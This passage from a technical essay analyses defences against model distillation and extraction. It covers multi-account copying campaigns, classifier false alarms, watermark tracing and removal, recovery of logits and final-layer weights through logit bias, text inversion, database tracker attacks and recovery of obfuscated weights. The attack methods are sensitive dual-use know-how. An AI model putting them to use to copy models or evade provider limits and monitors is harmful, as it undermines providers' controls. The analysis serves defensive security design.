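In Das's example, the gate refuses request 101 because the provider knows which company is asking and has counted its first 100 responses. If the company could open 24,000 accounts under different names, each with its own allowance of 100, it could collect 2.4 million responses. Every account's count would be correct, so storing the counts where no snapshot can reset them would not help.

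A copier with $k$ accounts and a budget of $B$ answers for each can collect $kB$ answers. To keep the total below $M$, the provider has to set

$$B < \frac{M}{k}$$

The s1 project sent 59,029 questions to Gemini. Spread across 24,000 accounts, that would be fewer than three questions per account. The roughly 800,000 samples used to train DeepSeek's student models would come to about 33 per account. No company could sell a service with limits low enough to prevent collection on that scale.

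### Many accounts, few requests each

The figure of 24,000 accounts comes from Anthropic's accusation in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about that many fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 667 exchanges per account, but the campaigns differed greatly in size. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so those accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

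A campaign against OpenAI used far fewer requests per user. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes attempts since early July to extract protected reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that on 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from over 4,000 users, an average of at most four each. OpenAI did not say how many succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI then found related prompts from more than 15,000 users. OpenAI says it had stopped the whole cluster by 28 July.

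Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a third pattern. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or about 56 requests per account. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports Anthropic's claim that people had sent these requests to Moonshot's own Kimi models and Moonshot secretly forwarded them. Because the requests came from real customers, a monitor would have had trouble distinguishing them from ordinary use.

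The largest campaign also had the busiest accounts. WDEZ, an American radio station, carried a report that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, over 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

| Campaign, as the target describes it | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, Claude | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 667 |
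| Reasoning extraction, OpenAI, two days | 16,000 | over 4,000 | at most 4 |
| Moonshot's relay, Claude, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |
| Alibaba, Claude, one peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | up to about 860 |

A limit of 100 requests per account per day would have cut the Alibaba campaign's peak to about 350,000 exchanges a day. The operators would have needed about 30,000 accounts to get back to 3 million. Anthropic now describes networks large enough to do this. In February, the largest network it mentioned ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and by October, according to CNN Chile, Anthropic was describing networks with hundreds of thousands. Limits per account make collection slower and more expensive, but they don't cap the total that can be collected.

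### Who was behind them?

A provider can enforce a shared budget across accounts knowing only that they belong together. Identifying the company behind them takes more evidence, and outsiders have seen very little of that evidence.

In its February post, Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns "with high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot accounts with the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax traffic matched that company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. These are sensible grounds for attribution, but Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't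 check it.

OpenAI was more cautious about the July campaign. It attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot but said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to one actor. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

Three US agencies make the strongest accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) to the three from February. It says that the firms took billions of tokens, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The advisory gets at least one detail wrong. It lists GPT-5 among the models that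 DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. This error doesn't refute the main claim, but it is a reason to want the underlying evidence.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September as lacking factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry is right about the technique, but that does not address the fraudulent accounts. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy had called a similar accusation in an earlier White House memo "pure slander". Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 came from distillation.

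The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of what the copiers gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact", because a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse and using them well is a research problem. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify them precisely.

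### Finding accounts that belong together

The most direct response is to make accounts harder to open. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes copiers used most, and OpenAI strengthened its sign-up controls. But CNN Chile reports that the copiers' networks use false identities and stolen payment methods, so a name and a working card don't reliably show who is opening an account.

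Checks at sign-up also miss resellers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but proxy services there resell it. The provider sees the proxy's accounts, not the people using them, so one customer can appear as thousands of accounts. The US agencies add that some third-party services automatically hide data that would identify users, and that Chinese firms buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

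Providers therefore also look for links between accounts. In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It gives the example of a prompt that asks for careful data analysis. One such request looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is building a training set. Once the provider links the accounts, it can apply one shared budget to all of them.

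Linking accounts can group unrelated users together or miss accounts run by the same copier. A university's students may share a network address and send near-identical questions on the day an assignment is due. A copier can vary the wording and timing of requests, and the network with more than 20,000 accounts mixed its distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, which would catch a hurried copier but not one who sends four requests from each account.

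Copiers also divide their traffic between companies. A model may be available from its developer, from several cloud platforms and through resellers, and each sees only part of the traffic. This is why Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies all want providers to share what they find. Das's gate has the same limitation, since one company's count does not include what a partner's platform has released.

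A provider can ban accounts once it has linked them. Just Security writes that when Anthropic did so, new accounts replaced them within hours. Speed therefore matters more than the number of bans. Anthropic now says it sometimes acts in less than two hours. At the Alibaba campaign's peak rate, an account would collect about 70 answers in two hours, so collecting 151 million would take more than two million accounts. A copier could send queries faster from each account, but the accounts would then be easier to notice.

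### One false alarm in a thousand

A classifier evaluates the request itself, so unlike a query limit, it can stop the first request from a new account. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage system that Anthropic uses to recognise and block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning.

Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent, meaning that the system wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand. If that rate applies to all traffic, a billion legitimate requests could produce up to a million false alarms. How many of the blocked requests are innocent depends on how common extraction is. Let $N$ be the number of legitimate requests, $A$ the number of extraction attempts, $f$ the false positive rate and $r$ the share of attempts that the classifier catches. The share of blocked requests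 that really are extraction attempts is

$$\frac{rA}{rA + fN}$$

Suppose a billion legitimate requests arrive alongside a million attempts, and the classifier catches 99 per cent of the attempts. It then blocks 990,000 attempts and up to a million legitimate requests, so about half of the requests it blocks may be legitimate. With only 16,000 attempts, as in OpenAI's two days in July, more than 98 per cent of the blocked requests may be legitimate.

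A false alarm that blocks a question is a nuisance for a customer who can rephrase it, but a ban is much more serious. An honest customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.1 per cent rate, if the errors are independent. If the provider waits for five alarms before banning anyone, the chance of a wrongful ban falls to about 0.4 per cent. (In practice the errors will cluster, because someone whose work resembles extraction will set off the classifier repeatedly.) But an account that sends only four requests can never reach five alarms, so a copier can avoid a ban by spreading the work across many such accounts, unless the provider adds up the alarms across linked accounts.

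Copiers can also search for requests that the classifier misses. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic saw one laboratory test 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. A classifier that blocked 99.9 per cent of them would still let 12 through, and the laboratory could reuse those. To make such searches expensive, Anthropic tightened usage limits for accounts that persist and, on 24 September, began to charge for some blocked requests. It does this only in areas where it estimates that the false positive rate is below 0.1 per cent. The charge will deter copiers who pay with their own money more than those who use stolen cards. Innocent customers may also find it hard to accept, as KultureGeek points out in *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

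The US agencies recommend slightly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, without telling them, so that the data is less useful. Given the false alarms, some honest customers would also get worse answers without knowing it, and so could not appeal. The agencies also say that copiers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

### The October figures

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that its new measures had cut the number of reasoning tokens extracted in distillation attacks by about 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the figure as "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". CNN Chile reports that on some days the amount was too small to measure.

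Anthropic made these measurements on its own platform, and KultureGeek notes that they are not yet an independent audit. If the company counts only the extraction it recognises, the total will omit any new method that escapes detection. The percentages also do not isolate the classifier's effect, because Anthropic introduced faster bans and restrictions on moving reasoning records at around the same time.

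The figures concern reasoning, which Anthropic calls the most valuable data for a copier. They do not show a similar fall in the collection of ordinary answers. A request for hidden reasoning has a recognisable purpose, but a request to fix a program looks the same whether a customer or a copier sends it.

Some of the fall may also have come from traffic moving elsewhere. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable 5 while developing its model GLM-5.3, then switched to an older Claude model and another laboratory's model when it noticed that the safeguards were degrading its attacks. A US government centre later judged GLM-5.3 the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities so far. Zhipu did not immediately reply to a request for comment, and nobody has shown how much the copied data contributed. Still, the case suggests a provider can protect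 its newest model without stopping the copier. The two-stage classifier covers five recent Claude models, and less advanced ones may not have it.

Anthropic concedes much of this. It expects copiers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely, and says it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new defences. It also says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic, which makes the effort credible but doesn't confirm the percentages. The drop is probably real, given its size, but results from the first weeks provide little evidence of how the defence will perform once copiers have adapted.

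### Tracing a copy afterwards

If some collection always succeeds, a provider may at least want to recognise the student later. One way is to watermark the text with a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposes a scheme in which the software uses the preceding token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then slightly raises the logits of the green ones. The division changes at every step, so no particular word stands out.

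Whoever has the key can count the green tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. In unmarked text of $T$ tokens, about $T/2$ will be green by chance, and the standard score for finding $G$ of them is

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

A student trained on marked text learns to imitate the teacher's token choices, so it produces slightly more green tokens than it otherwise would. If 52 per cent of its tokens are green, 100 tokens give a score of only 0.4, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 tokens the score is 4, which chance alone would produce about once in 30,000 tests. The provider can usually get that much text by querying the suspected student.

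In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues could detect that a student model had been trained on watermarked text even when only 5 per cent of its training text carried the watermark. The probability of such a result arising by chance was less than 1 in 100,000. However, Pan and colleagues showed in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) that a copier can remove the pattern the student inherits, either by rewording the text before training or by correcting the student's output afterwards. The absence of a watermark therefore doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on the provider's text. Detection also requires that the provider was already watermarking its text when the copier collected it.

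Fingerprinting needs no such preparation. The investigator gives the suspected student and its supposed teacher the same prompts and looks for similarities too specific to be coincidence, using other models as controls. Researchers who compared Kimi K3 with Claude and GPT models in August did roughly this, but they could not establish that distillation caused the similarities they found, since two models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same third source.

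Even a clear watermark would show only that the student had learned from the teacher's text, not how the student's maker had obtained that text. The maker may have used conversations people had posted online, as happened with the 2023 copies of ChatGPT. To link a student to a campaign, an investigator would also need the account records. To convince a court, a provider also has to reveal its secret key to someone or ask the court to trust the provider's own test.

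Tracing can support a lawsuit, a ban or a government sanction, and the threat of these may deter some companies. But it cannot take back the data or undo the training. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign unusually early, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but the operators already had their answers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, even its maker cannot take back their copies.

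## When does a permitted output carry the same information as a forbidden one?

Account limits and classifiers control who receives an output and how often, but they don't help a provider that has misjudged what the output contains. Suppose a provider forbids the release of logits but lets customers see the log-probability of every token. The rule protects nothing of value, because customers can recover the logits from the log-probabilities, up to an additive constant.

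Das tells designers to analyse "information equivalence", but he never defines the phrase in his draft. A useful definition must specify when one output can replace another and how much effort it takes to convert one into the other.

### Converting one output into another

The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one observation can replace another in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He considered observations whose probabilities depend on some unknown fact. Observation $Y$ is at least as informative as observation $X$ if someone who has $Y$, and does not know the fact, can produce $X$ from it, using random numbers if necessary. Let $P_X$ and $P_Y$ be tables of the observations' probabilities, with one row for each possible state of the fact. The condition is then

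$$P_X = P_Y\,G$$

where each row of $G$ gives the probabilities with which the conversion turns one value of $Y$ into the various values of $X$. The same $G$ must work whatever the fact turns out to be. Blackwell proved that this condition holds exactly when $Y$ serves every decision-maker at least as well as $X$, whatever they are trying to achieve. If the conversion works in both directions, the two observations are equivalent.

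Information theory has a related result, the data-processing inequality. The mutual information $I(S;Y)$ is the number of bits by which seeing $Y$ reduces an observer's uncertainty about a secret $S$, on average. If someone computes $X$ from $Y$ without any other access to the secret, then

$$I(S;X) \le I(S;Y)$$

so no calculation can add information that the output did not already contain.

Suppose a model has one of four equally likely sizes, numbered 0 to 3, so learning the size takes two bits. One permitted output reveals whether the number is at least 2, and another reveals whether it is odd. Each provides one bit, but neither can be worked out from the other, so two outputs with the same number of bits need not be equivalent. Together they reveal the size, so a provider that approves outputs one at a time could disclose it even if no single output does.

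Neither result accounts for the computing power needed to recover the information. By Blackwell's standard, an encrypted weight file is about as informative as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could try every key until one produced a working model.

A definition for release rules therefore needs a price. Let $X$ be the protected information and $Y_1, \ldots, Y_n$ the permitted outputs. The outputs reveal $X$ at a price of $n$ outputs and $c$ units of computation if some procedure $A$, costing no more than $c$, satisfies

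$$\Pr\left[\,\text{dist}\big(A(Y_1,\ldots,Y_n),\,X\big) \le \varepsilon\,\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error that still leaves the result useful, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. Full equivalence also requires a feasible conversion from $X$ back to the permitted outputs, but a provider protecting $X$ only needs to worry about conversion from the permitted outputs to $X$, which the formula describes.

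### Estimating probabilities from text

Anyone who has a model's token probabilities can draw tokens from them. The reverse conversion, from drawn tokens to probabilities, takes many draws. To estimate a probability $p$ to within $e$ with 95 per cent confidence, an observer needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

draws. For a probability of 0.2 and an error of 0.01, that is about 6,150. A determined customer could afford this for one position in one text.

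The probabilities of rare tokens take far more draws to estimate. A token with a probability of one in a million has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing at all in a million draws, and estimating its probability to within a tenth of its value would take about 384 million draws. Sampled text is therefore a workable substitute for the probabilities of common tokens, but not for the complete list of 100,000 values.

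The settings a customer controls can change how many queries it takes to recover logits from text. Many services let customers choose the temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax is applied. Doubling it from 1 to 2 takes the square root of every ratio between probabilities, so a token that was a million times less likely than the most likely token becomes only a thousand times less likely. Although the customer still receives only text, Carlini and colleagues warn that unrestricted temperature settings could leak logits over a series of queries.

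### Recovering the final layer

Logits can also be converted into weights, as the extraction of OpenAI's final matrices showed. If $h$ is a hidden state of $d$ numbers and $W$ is the final matrix, with one row for each token, the logits are

$$z = Wh$$

Take a model with a vocabulary of only four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. Its matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts give these logits:

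| Hidden state (not visible to the customer) | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The last row is twice the middle row minus the top one. Every later row will also be a combination of the first two, so the customer can tell that the hidden state has two numbers. The logit of C is always the sum of the logits of A and B, and the logit of D is always twice that of A minus that of B. If the provider now hides C and D but still shows A and B, a customer who kept the first two rows can calculate the hidden logits.

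A real model rounds its numbers, so the combinations are never exact. Researchers therefore use the singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in a set of vectors and measures how much the vectors vary along each. After the $d$-th direction, the variation drops sharply to the level of rounding errors. Carlini and colleagues checked this on open models of known width and found 2,047 dimensions in a Pythia model that has 2,048. They came within two of the 8,192 in the largest LLaMA. For the smallest GPT-2 they found 757 instead of 768, because that model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

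The same calculation gives the matrix up to a linear change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

so a model with the matrix $WG$ and suitably adjusted hidden states would produce identical logits. No number of logits can show which version the provider uses. Production models commonly store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, and in principle only one version would fit such a coarse grid, but finding it is computationally hard in general.

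Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned complete logit vectors, but several returned log-probabilities for the top few tokens and let customers add a chosen number, called a logit bias, to the logits of particular tokens. Developers use logit bias to block unwanted words, among other things. A large bias can also bring any chosen token into the top few, where the customer can read its log-probability, compare it with that of a fixed token and subtract the known bias. The researchers rebuilt the full vector by repeating this across the vocabulary, so the two permitted features together gave customers the same information as the output that the services did not offer.

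They did this to five OpenAI models:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were right and asked the team not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 probability vectors from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, a power of two, and that faulty outputs had inflated the count. The guess is plausible, but the evidence for the 4,600 to 4,650 range is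 much stronger.

Finlayson and colleagues also showed that extraction takes fewer API calls after the first success. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, rebuilding one full vector takes about 20,000 calls. Once someone knows which combinations of logits are possible, about 800 calls are enough, because the remaining values can be calculated from those already measured. That person can also publish what they know about the possible combinations for others to use. A provider's estimate of how many calls a conversion takes may therefore become outdated even if its service doesn't change.

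### Closing the interface

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs in ways that resembled defences Carlini and colleagues had proposed. One was to refuse any request that uses both a logit bias and log-probabilities, since having both makes the attack ten times cheaper. OpenAI had done something similar in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt in the output.

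Customers who can set a logit bias can still recover logits when a service hides all log-probabilities. They find how large a bias is needed to make the model output a given token, which reveals that token's logit relative to the others. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were visible. Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI was relying on the inefficiency of such methods. They knew of no way to recover full vectors from a service without a logit bias, but removing the bias option would take a useful tool away from honest developers.

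A provider could also mislead an attacker about the model's width. Carlini and colleagues made the smallest GPT-2 appear to be 1,024 dimensions wide by adding small random contributions to its logits, which barely affects the answers.

Finlayson and colleagues would rather leave the leak open, because customers can use it to check what a provider is serving. The set of possible logit vectors is a signature that changes when the final layer changes. If the logits for a prompt change but the signature does not, the provider has probably altered a hidden instruction or updated only other parts of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of exposing this one layer, so the case for openness is reasonable. It would be weaker if the interface exposed more of the weights.

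A limit on the number of outputs, such as the 100 responses allowed in Das's example, could protect a large model against this attack. A hundred full vectors contain at most 100 independent directions, so a customer who has them learns only that the hidden size is at least 100. Even with unlimited computing power, the customer couldn't establish from them that the size is 4,096.

The answer depends on what counts as a response, which Das lets the provider choose. If a response contains a full vector for each of 1,000 tokens, five responses contain 5,000 vectors, enough to reveal a size of 4,096. The limit should therefore count vectors rather than responses. It should also cover customers who work together, since 41 customers with 100 vectors each would have 4,100 in total.

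### From numbers back to text

Protected information may also be text, such as a provider's hidden instructions, a customer's document or a model's reasoning. Inversion means recovering text from the numbers that a model computed from it.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and search systems compare embeddings to find similar documents. An embedding can reveal the exact text, even though it can look like a safe summary. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues trained a model to guess the text behind an embedding. Their method repeatedly computes the embedding of its own guess, compares it with the target and corrects the guess. It recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly. An embedding of 768 numbers with 16 bits each has 12,288 bits, more than enough for 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, which carry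 at most about 480 bits.

Token probabilities also reveal the text that came before them. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from next-token probabilities. With Llama-2 7B, it recovered 27 per cent of prompts exactly. A provider that shows full probabilities may therefore reveal its secret instructions to a customer who never asks about them. Finlayson and colleagues note that cheaper access to full probability vectors also makes inversion cheaper.

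Even a short list of logits can contain information beyond the answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict attributes that the query had not asked about. The probes did better than chance with only the top 20 logits and as few as 100 data points. The paper also compared two sets of numbers of the same size. One traced the top two logits through all the model's layers (33 to 41), and the other contained only the highest logits from the last layer. The probes predicted the attributes about equally well from either set. A provider might therefore protect the layer-by-layer record as internal data but release final logits that reveal about as much about these attributes. Still, predicting some attributes better than chance is much weaker than recovering a whole input.

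The strongest result, proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025), is that for almost every possible setting of a transformer's weights, different texts produce different hidden states. The paper also gives an efficient way to recover the text from its hidden states. The hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so someone who knows the earlier tokens can try each possible next token until the computed state matches the observed one. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 3.2 million trials, whereas trying complete texts would take up to $32{,}000^{100}$.

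The proof assumes exact numbers. Rounding could in principle give two texts the same hidden states, but billions of comparisons on six models found no such pair. The method requires the model's weights, so an ordinary customer of a closed service can't use it. It matters more when a provider shares hidden states with a contractor who runs the same model, or serves a model whose weights anyone can download. In those cases, withholding the reasoning text while sending its hidden states would not keep the reasoning secret.

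### Permitted totals and a forbidden record

Statistical databases raised the same problem decades earlier. A census office or an employer may want to publish totals and averages without revealing anything about an individual, and an obvious rule is to refuse questions about very small groups. Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) how to defeat such a rule using only permitted questions.

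Suppose a company has 20 employees, ten in Leeds and ten in York. Its salary database gives only totals that cover between 5 and 15 people. Someone who wants the director's salary asks for four totals:

| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds staff | 10 | 400,000 |
| York staff | 10 | 420,000 |
| Leeds staff or the director | 10 | 400,000 |
| York staff or the director | 11 | 513,000 |

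The last two totals add up to 913,000 and the first two to 820,000. The difference, 93,000, is the director's salary. The questioner did not need to know in advance which office the director works in.

The Leeds staff are the tracker in this example. If $T$ is the tracker, $\bar{T}$ is everyone else and $q$ is the total for a group, then for any group $C$

$$q(C) = q(C \text{ or } T) + q(C \text{ or } \bar{T}) - q(T) - q(\bar{T})$$

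If the database refuses queries about groups of fewer than $k$ people or more than $n-k$, any group with between $2k$ and $n-2k$ members can serve as a tracker for every small group the database is meant to protect. Raising $k$ a little does not solve the problem.

Making permitted answers slightly inaccurate may not protect the secret information. *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) studies a database that holds one secret bit for each of $n$ people and gives approximate counts of how many people in a chosen group have a 1. If the errors are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, an attacker can reconstruct nearly all the bits with a feasible amount of querying and computation. For 10,000 people, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100, so errors of two or three people in each count would offer little protection.

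Dinur and Nissim also found that smaller errors can be enough if the attacker may ask far fewer questions than there are people. The limit of 100 logit vectors is similar, and works because recovering the layer takes many more. Later work on differential privacy developed this idea by bounding how much each answer can reveal about any one person and adding up the bounds over all the answers. A release gate that counts responses doesn't measure how much each one reveals, so it treats a response with one probability the same as a response with 100,000 unless its policy distinguishes between them.

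### Weights in another form

Some customers, such as hospitals with confidential patient data, cannot send their text to an outside service. Weight-release schemes are meant to let them run a model on their own computers without getting its original weights. One scheme, TaylorMLP, replaces some of the weights in each layer with other numbers that give almost the same results. It also makes the model run up to eight times slower, so that a developer can give away the slow version and keep the fast one for authorised users.

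Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, recovered the original weights from the published numbers. TaylorMLP gets its name from the Taylor series, which approximates a function by a sum of powers. If $w$ is a secret weight, $f$ is a known function in the network and $x$ is an unknown number that depends on another secret weight, the scheme publishes several coefficients of the form

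$$\theta_n = \frac{w\,f^{(n)}(x)}{n!}$$

where $f^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th derivative of $f$. A single coefficient does not reveal $w$, because $x$ is unknown. But all the coefficients contain the same $w$, so dividing one by another removes it and leaves an equation for $x$ alone.

For example, let $f(x) = x^3$, $w = 0.5$ and $x = 2$. The derivatives $3x^2$ and $6x$ both equal 12, so the scheme publishes $\theta_1 = 0.5 \times 12 = 6$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5 \times 12 / 2 = 3$. For this function, $\theta_1/\theta_2 = x$, so the attacker divides 6 by 3 to get $x = 2$, computes that the first derivative is 12, and divides 6 by 12 to get the weight, 0.5. The functions in real language models are more complicated, but a computer can solve the same kind of equation numerically.

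Yang and colleagues tested the attack on six models with up to 13 billion weights. They recovered between 99.76 and 100 per cent of the weights that TaylorMLP had transformed, counting a weight as recovered if the error was below 1 per cent. For the largest model, they recovered 2.8 billion weights in less than ten minutes on a computer without a GPU, for about 22 cents. The few failures came from rounding errors. The published file looked nothing like the original, but it contained extra numbers that supplied the equations needed to recover the weights.

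Yang and colleagues want future schemes to come with a precise security claim and a proof. Their basic requirement is that no efficient attacker can turn the released file into a close copy of the original weights, which is the same kind of condition as the definition of revealing $X$ above. They consider it too weak for practical use, because an attacker may not need the original weights. For a scheme that slows the model down, a better requirement is that nobody can get the model's answers from the released file with less computation than running it as intended takes. An attacker who compressed the released numbers into a faster model would violate that requirement without recovering any of the original weights.

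Another approach is to leave most of a model's layers readable and keep the rest in a trusted execution environment on the customer's premises. Running the whole model there would be too slow, so earlier designs hid only the last layer or so. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* against an attacker who knows the architecture of the hidden part. The attacker replaces that part with untrained layers and trains them on the system's own outputs, using about 51,000 examples, or up to 500,000 in stronger versions of the attack. None of this requires reading the protected memory.

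On Llama2-70B, Huang and colleagues found that such an attacker could regain nearly all of the model's abilities in six subject areas when only the top was hidden. Hiding the bottom two layers protected the model much better than hiding the top two, and almost as well as hiding all of them. Customers could adapt the model to their own tasks about equally well in both cases. Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, in which small errors in a copied early layer ruin the output of every layer above it, but their theorem assumes a simplified, infinitely deep transformer. The experiments are better evidence, although they cover only three training methods.

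### What a release rule has to cover

A rule that protects "logits" or "the weight file" by name covers only one form of the information. The fingerprint in Das's design has the same limitation, because it identifies an exact string of data. Converting log-probabilities into probabilities, or spelling them out in words, changes the fingerprint but keeps the information. Das also wants a protected component to check what kind of data is leaving instead of trusting its label. This check would catch log-probabilities falsely labelled as text, but a checker trained to recognise weight files could still miss a set of Taylor coefficients.

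The rule should therefore cover any output, or combination of outputs, from which someone could compute the protected information at a price worth paying. This is harder to enforce than a list of file types because no provider can examine every possible calculation. But a provider can have a team try to reconstruct the protected information from a proposed feature and everything customers can already see. The final-layer attack on OpenAI's models, for example, became cheap only when attackers could combine log-probabilities with a logit bias, so testing log-probabilities alone would not have exposed it.

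If the team fails, the conversion may still be possible, and someone may later find a more efficient method. The provider can then tighten the rule for new outputs, but the method will also work on any old outputs that customers have kept.

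## What if the same information can leave by another route?

Even if a release rule describes the right information and the gate enforces it without a mistake, a copy of the same data can sit in an error log that a support contractor can open. This can happen with every component working as intended, because the provider guarded only one of the two routes out.

### Complete mediation

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the missing requirement its usual name, complete mediation, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), as one of eight principles for designing secure systems. It means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Anderson's reference monitor had to meet much the same condition, but Saltzer and Schroeder added that the check must also work during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They also distrusted reusing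 the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

Suppose the partner company in Das's example has used up its 100 responses with log-probabilities, and the gate refuses request 101. The service then crashes, and an engineer looking for the cause switches on detailed logging, which records the log-probabilities behind every answer. If the partner's staff can read the log through a support portal, they get the log-probabilities for all their later requests, while the protected count stays at 100.

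Graph theory gives an exact version of the requirement. Draw a point for every place where information can be, and an arrow wherever data can move from one place to another. Let $S$ be the points that hold protected information, $O$ the points outside the provider's control and $R$ the release gates. Mediation is complete if

$$\text{every path from } S \text{ to } O \text{ passes through a point in } R$$

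One new arrow can break this condition. Fifty components have 2,450 possible arrows between them, and a fifty-first component adds 100 more. Most of these arrows will not exist in a real system, but the provider has to know which ones do.

### The ways out of a serving system

Das lists mostly technical routes around the gate, including debuggers, telemetry, storage, memory that the host computer can read, and links between accelerators. Information can also leave a commercial service through its partners, older products and employees.

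| Path | Protected information it could carry |
|---|---|
| Public interface | Log-probabilities or reasoning, through optional features, streamed output, error messages or calls to outside tools |
| Partner clouds | Everything the public interface can carry, and the weights if the partner's machines run the model |
| Older models | Reasoning written by newer models, if the older ones can read it |
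| Logs and telemetry | Prompts, reasoning text and selected log-probabilities |
| Crash dumps | Whatever was in memory, including weights, cached state and secret keys |
| Debugging tools | Logits, hidden states and other intermediate values |
| Device memory and interconnects | Weights, cached state, and hidden states on their way between chips |
| Backups | Old copies of weight files, logs and keys |
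| Staff access | Any of the above, depending on the employee's permissions |

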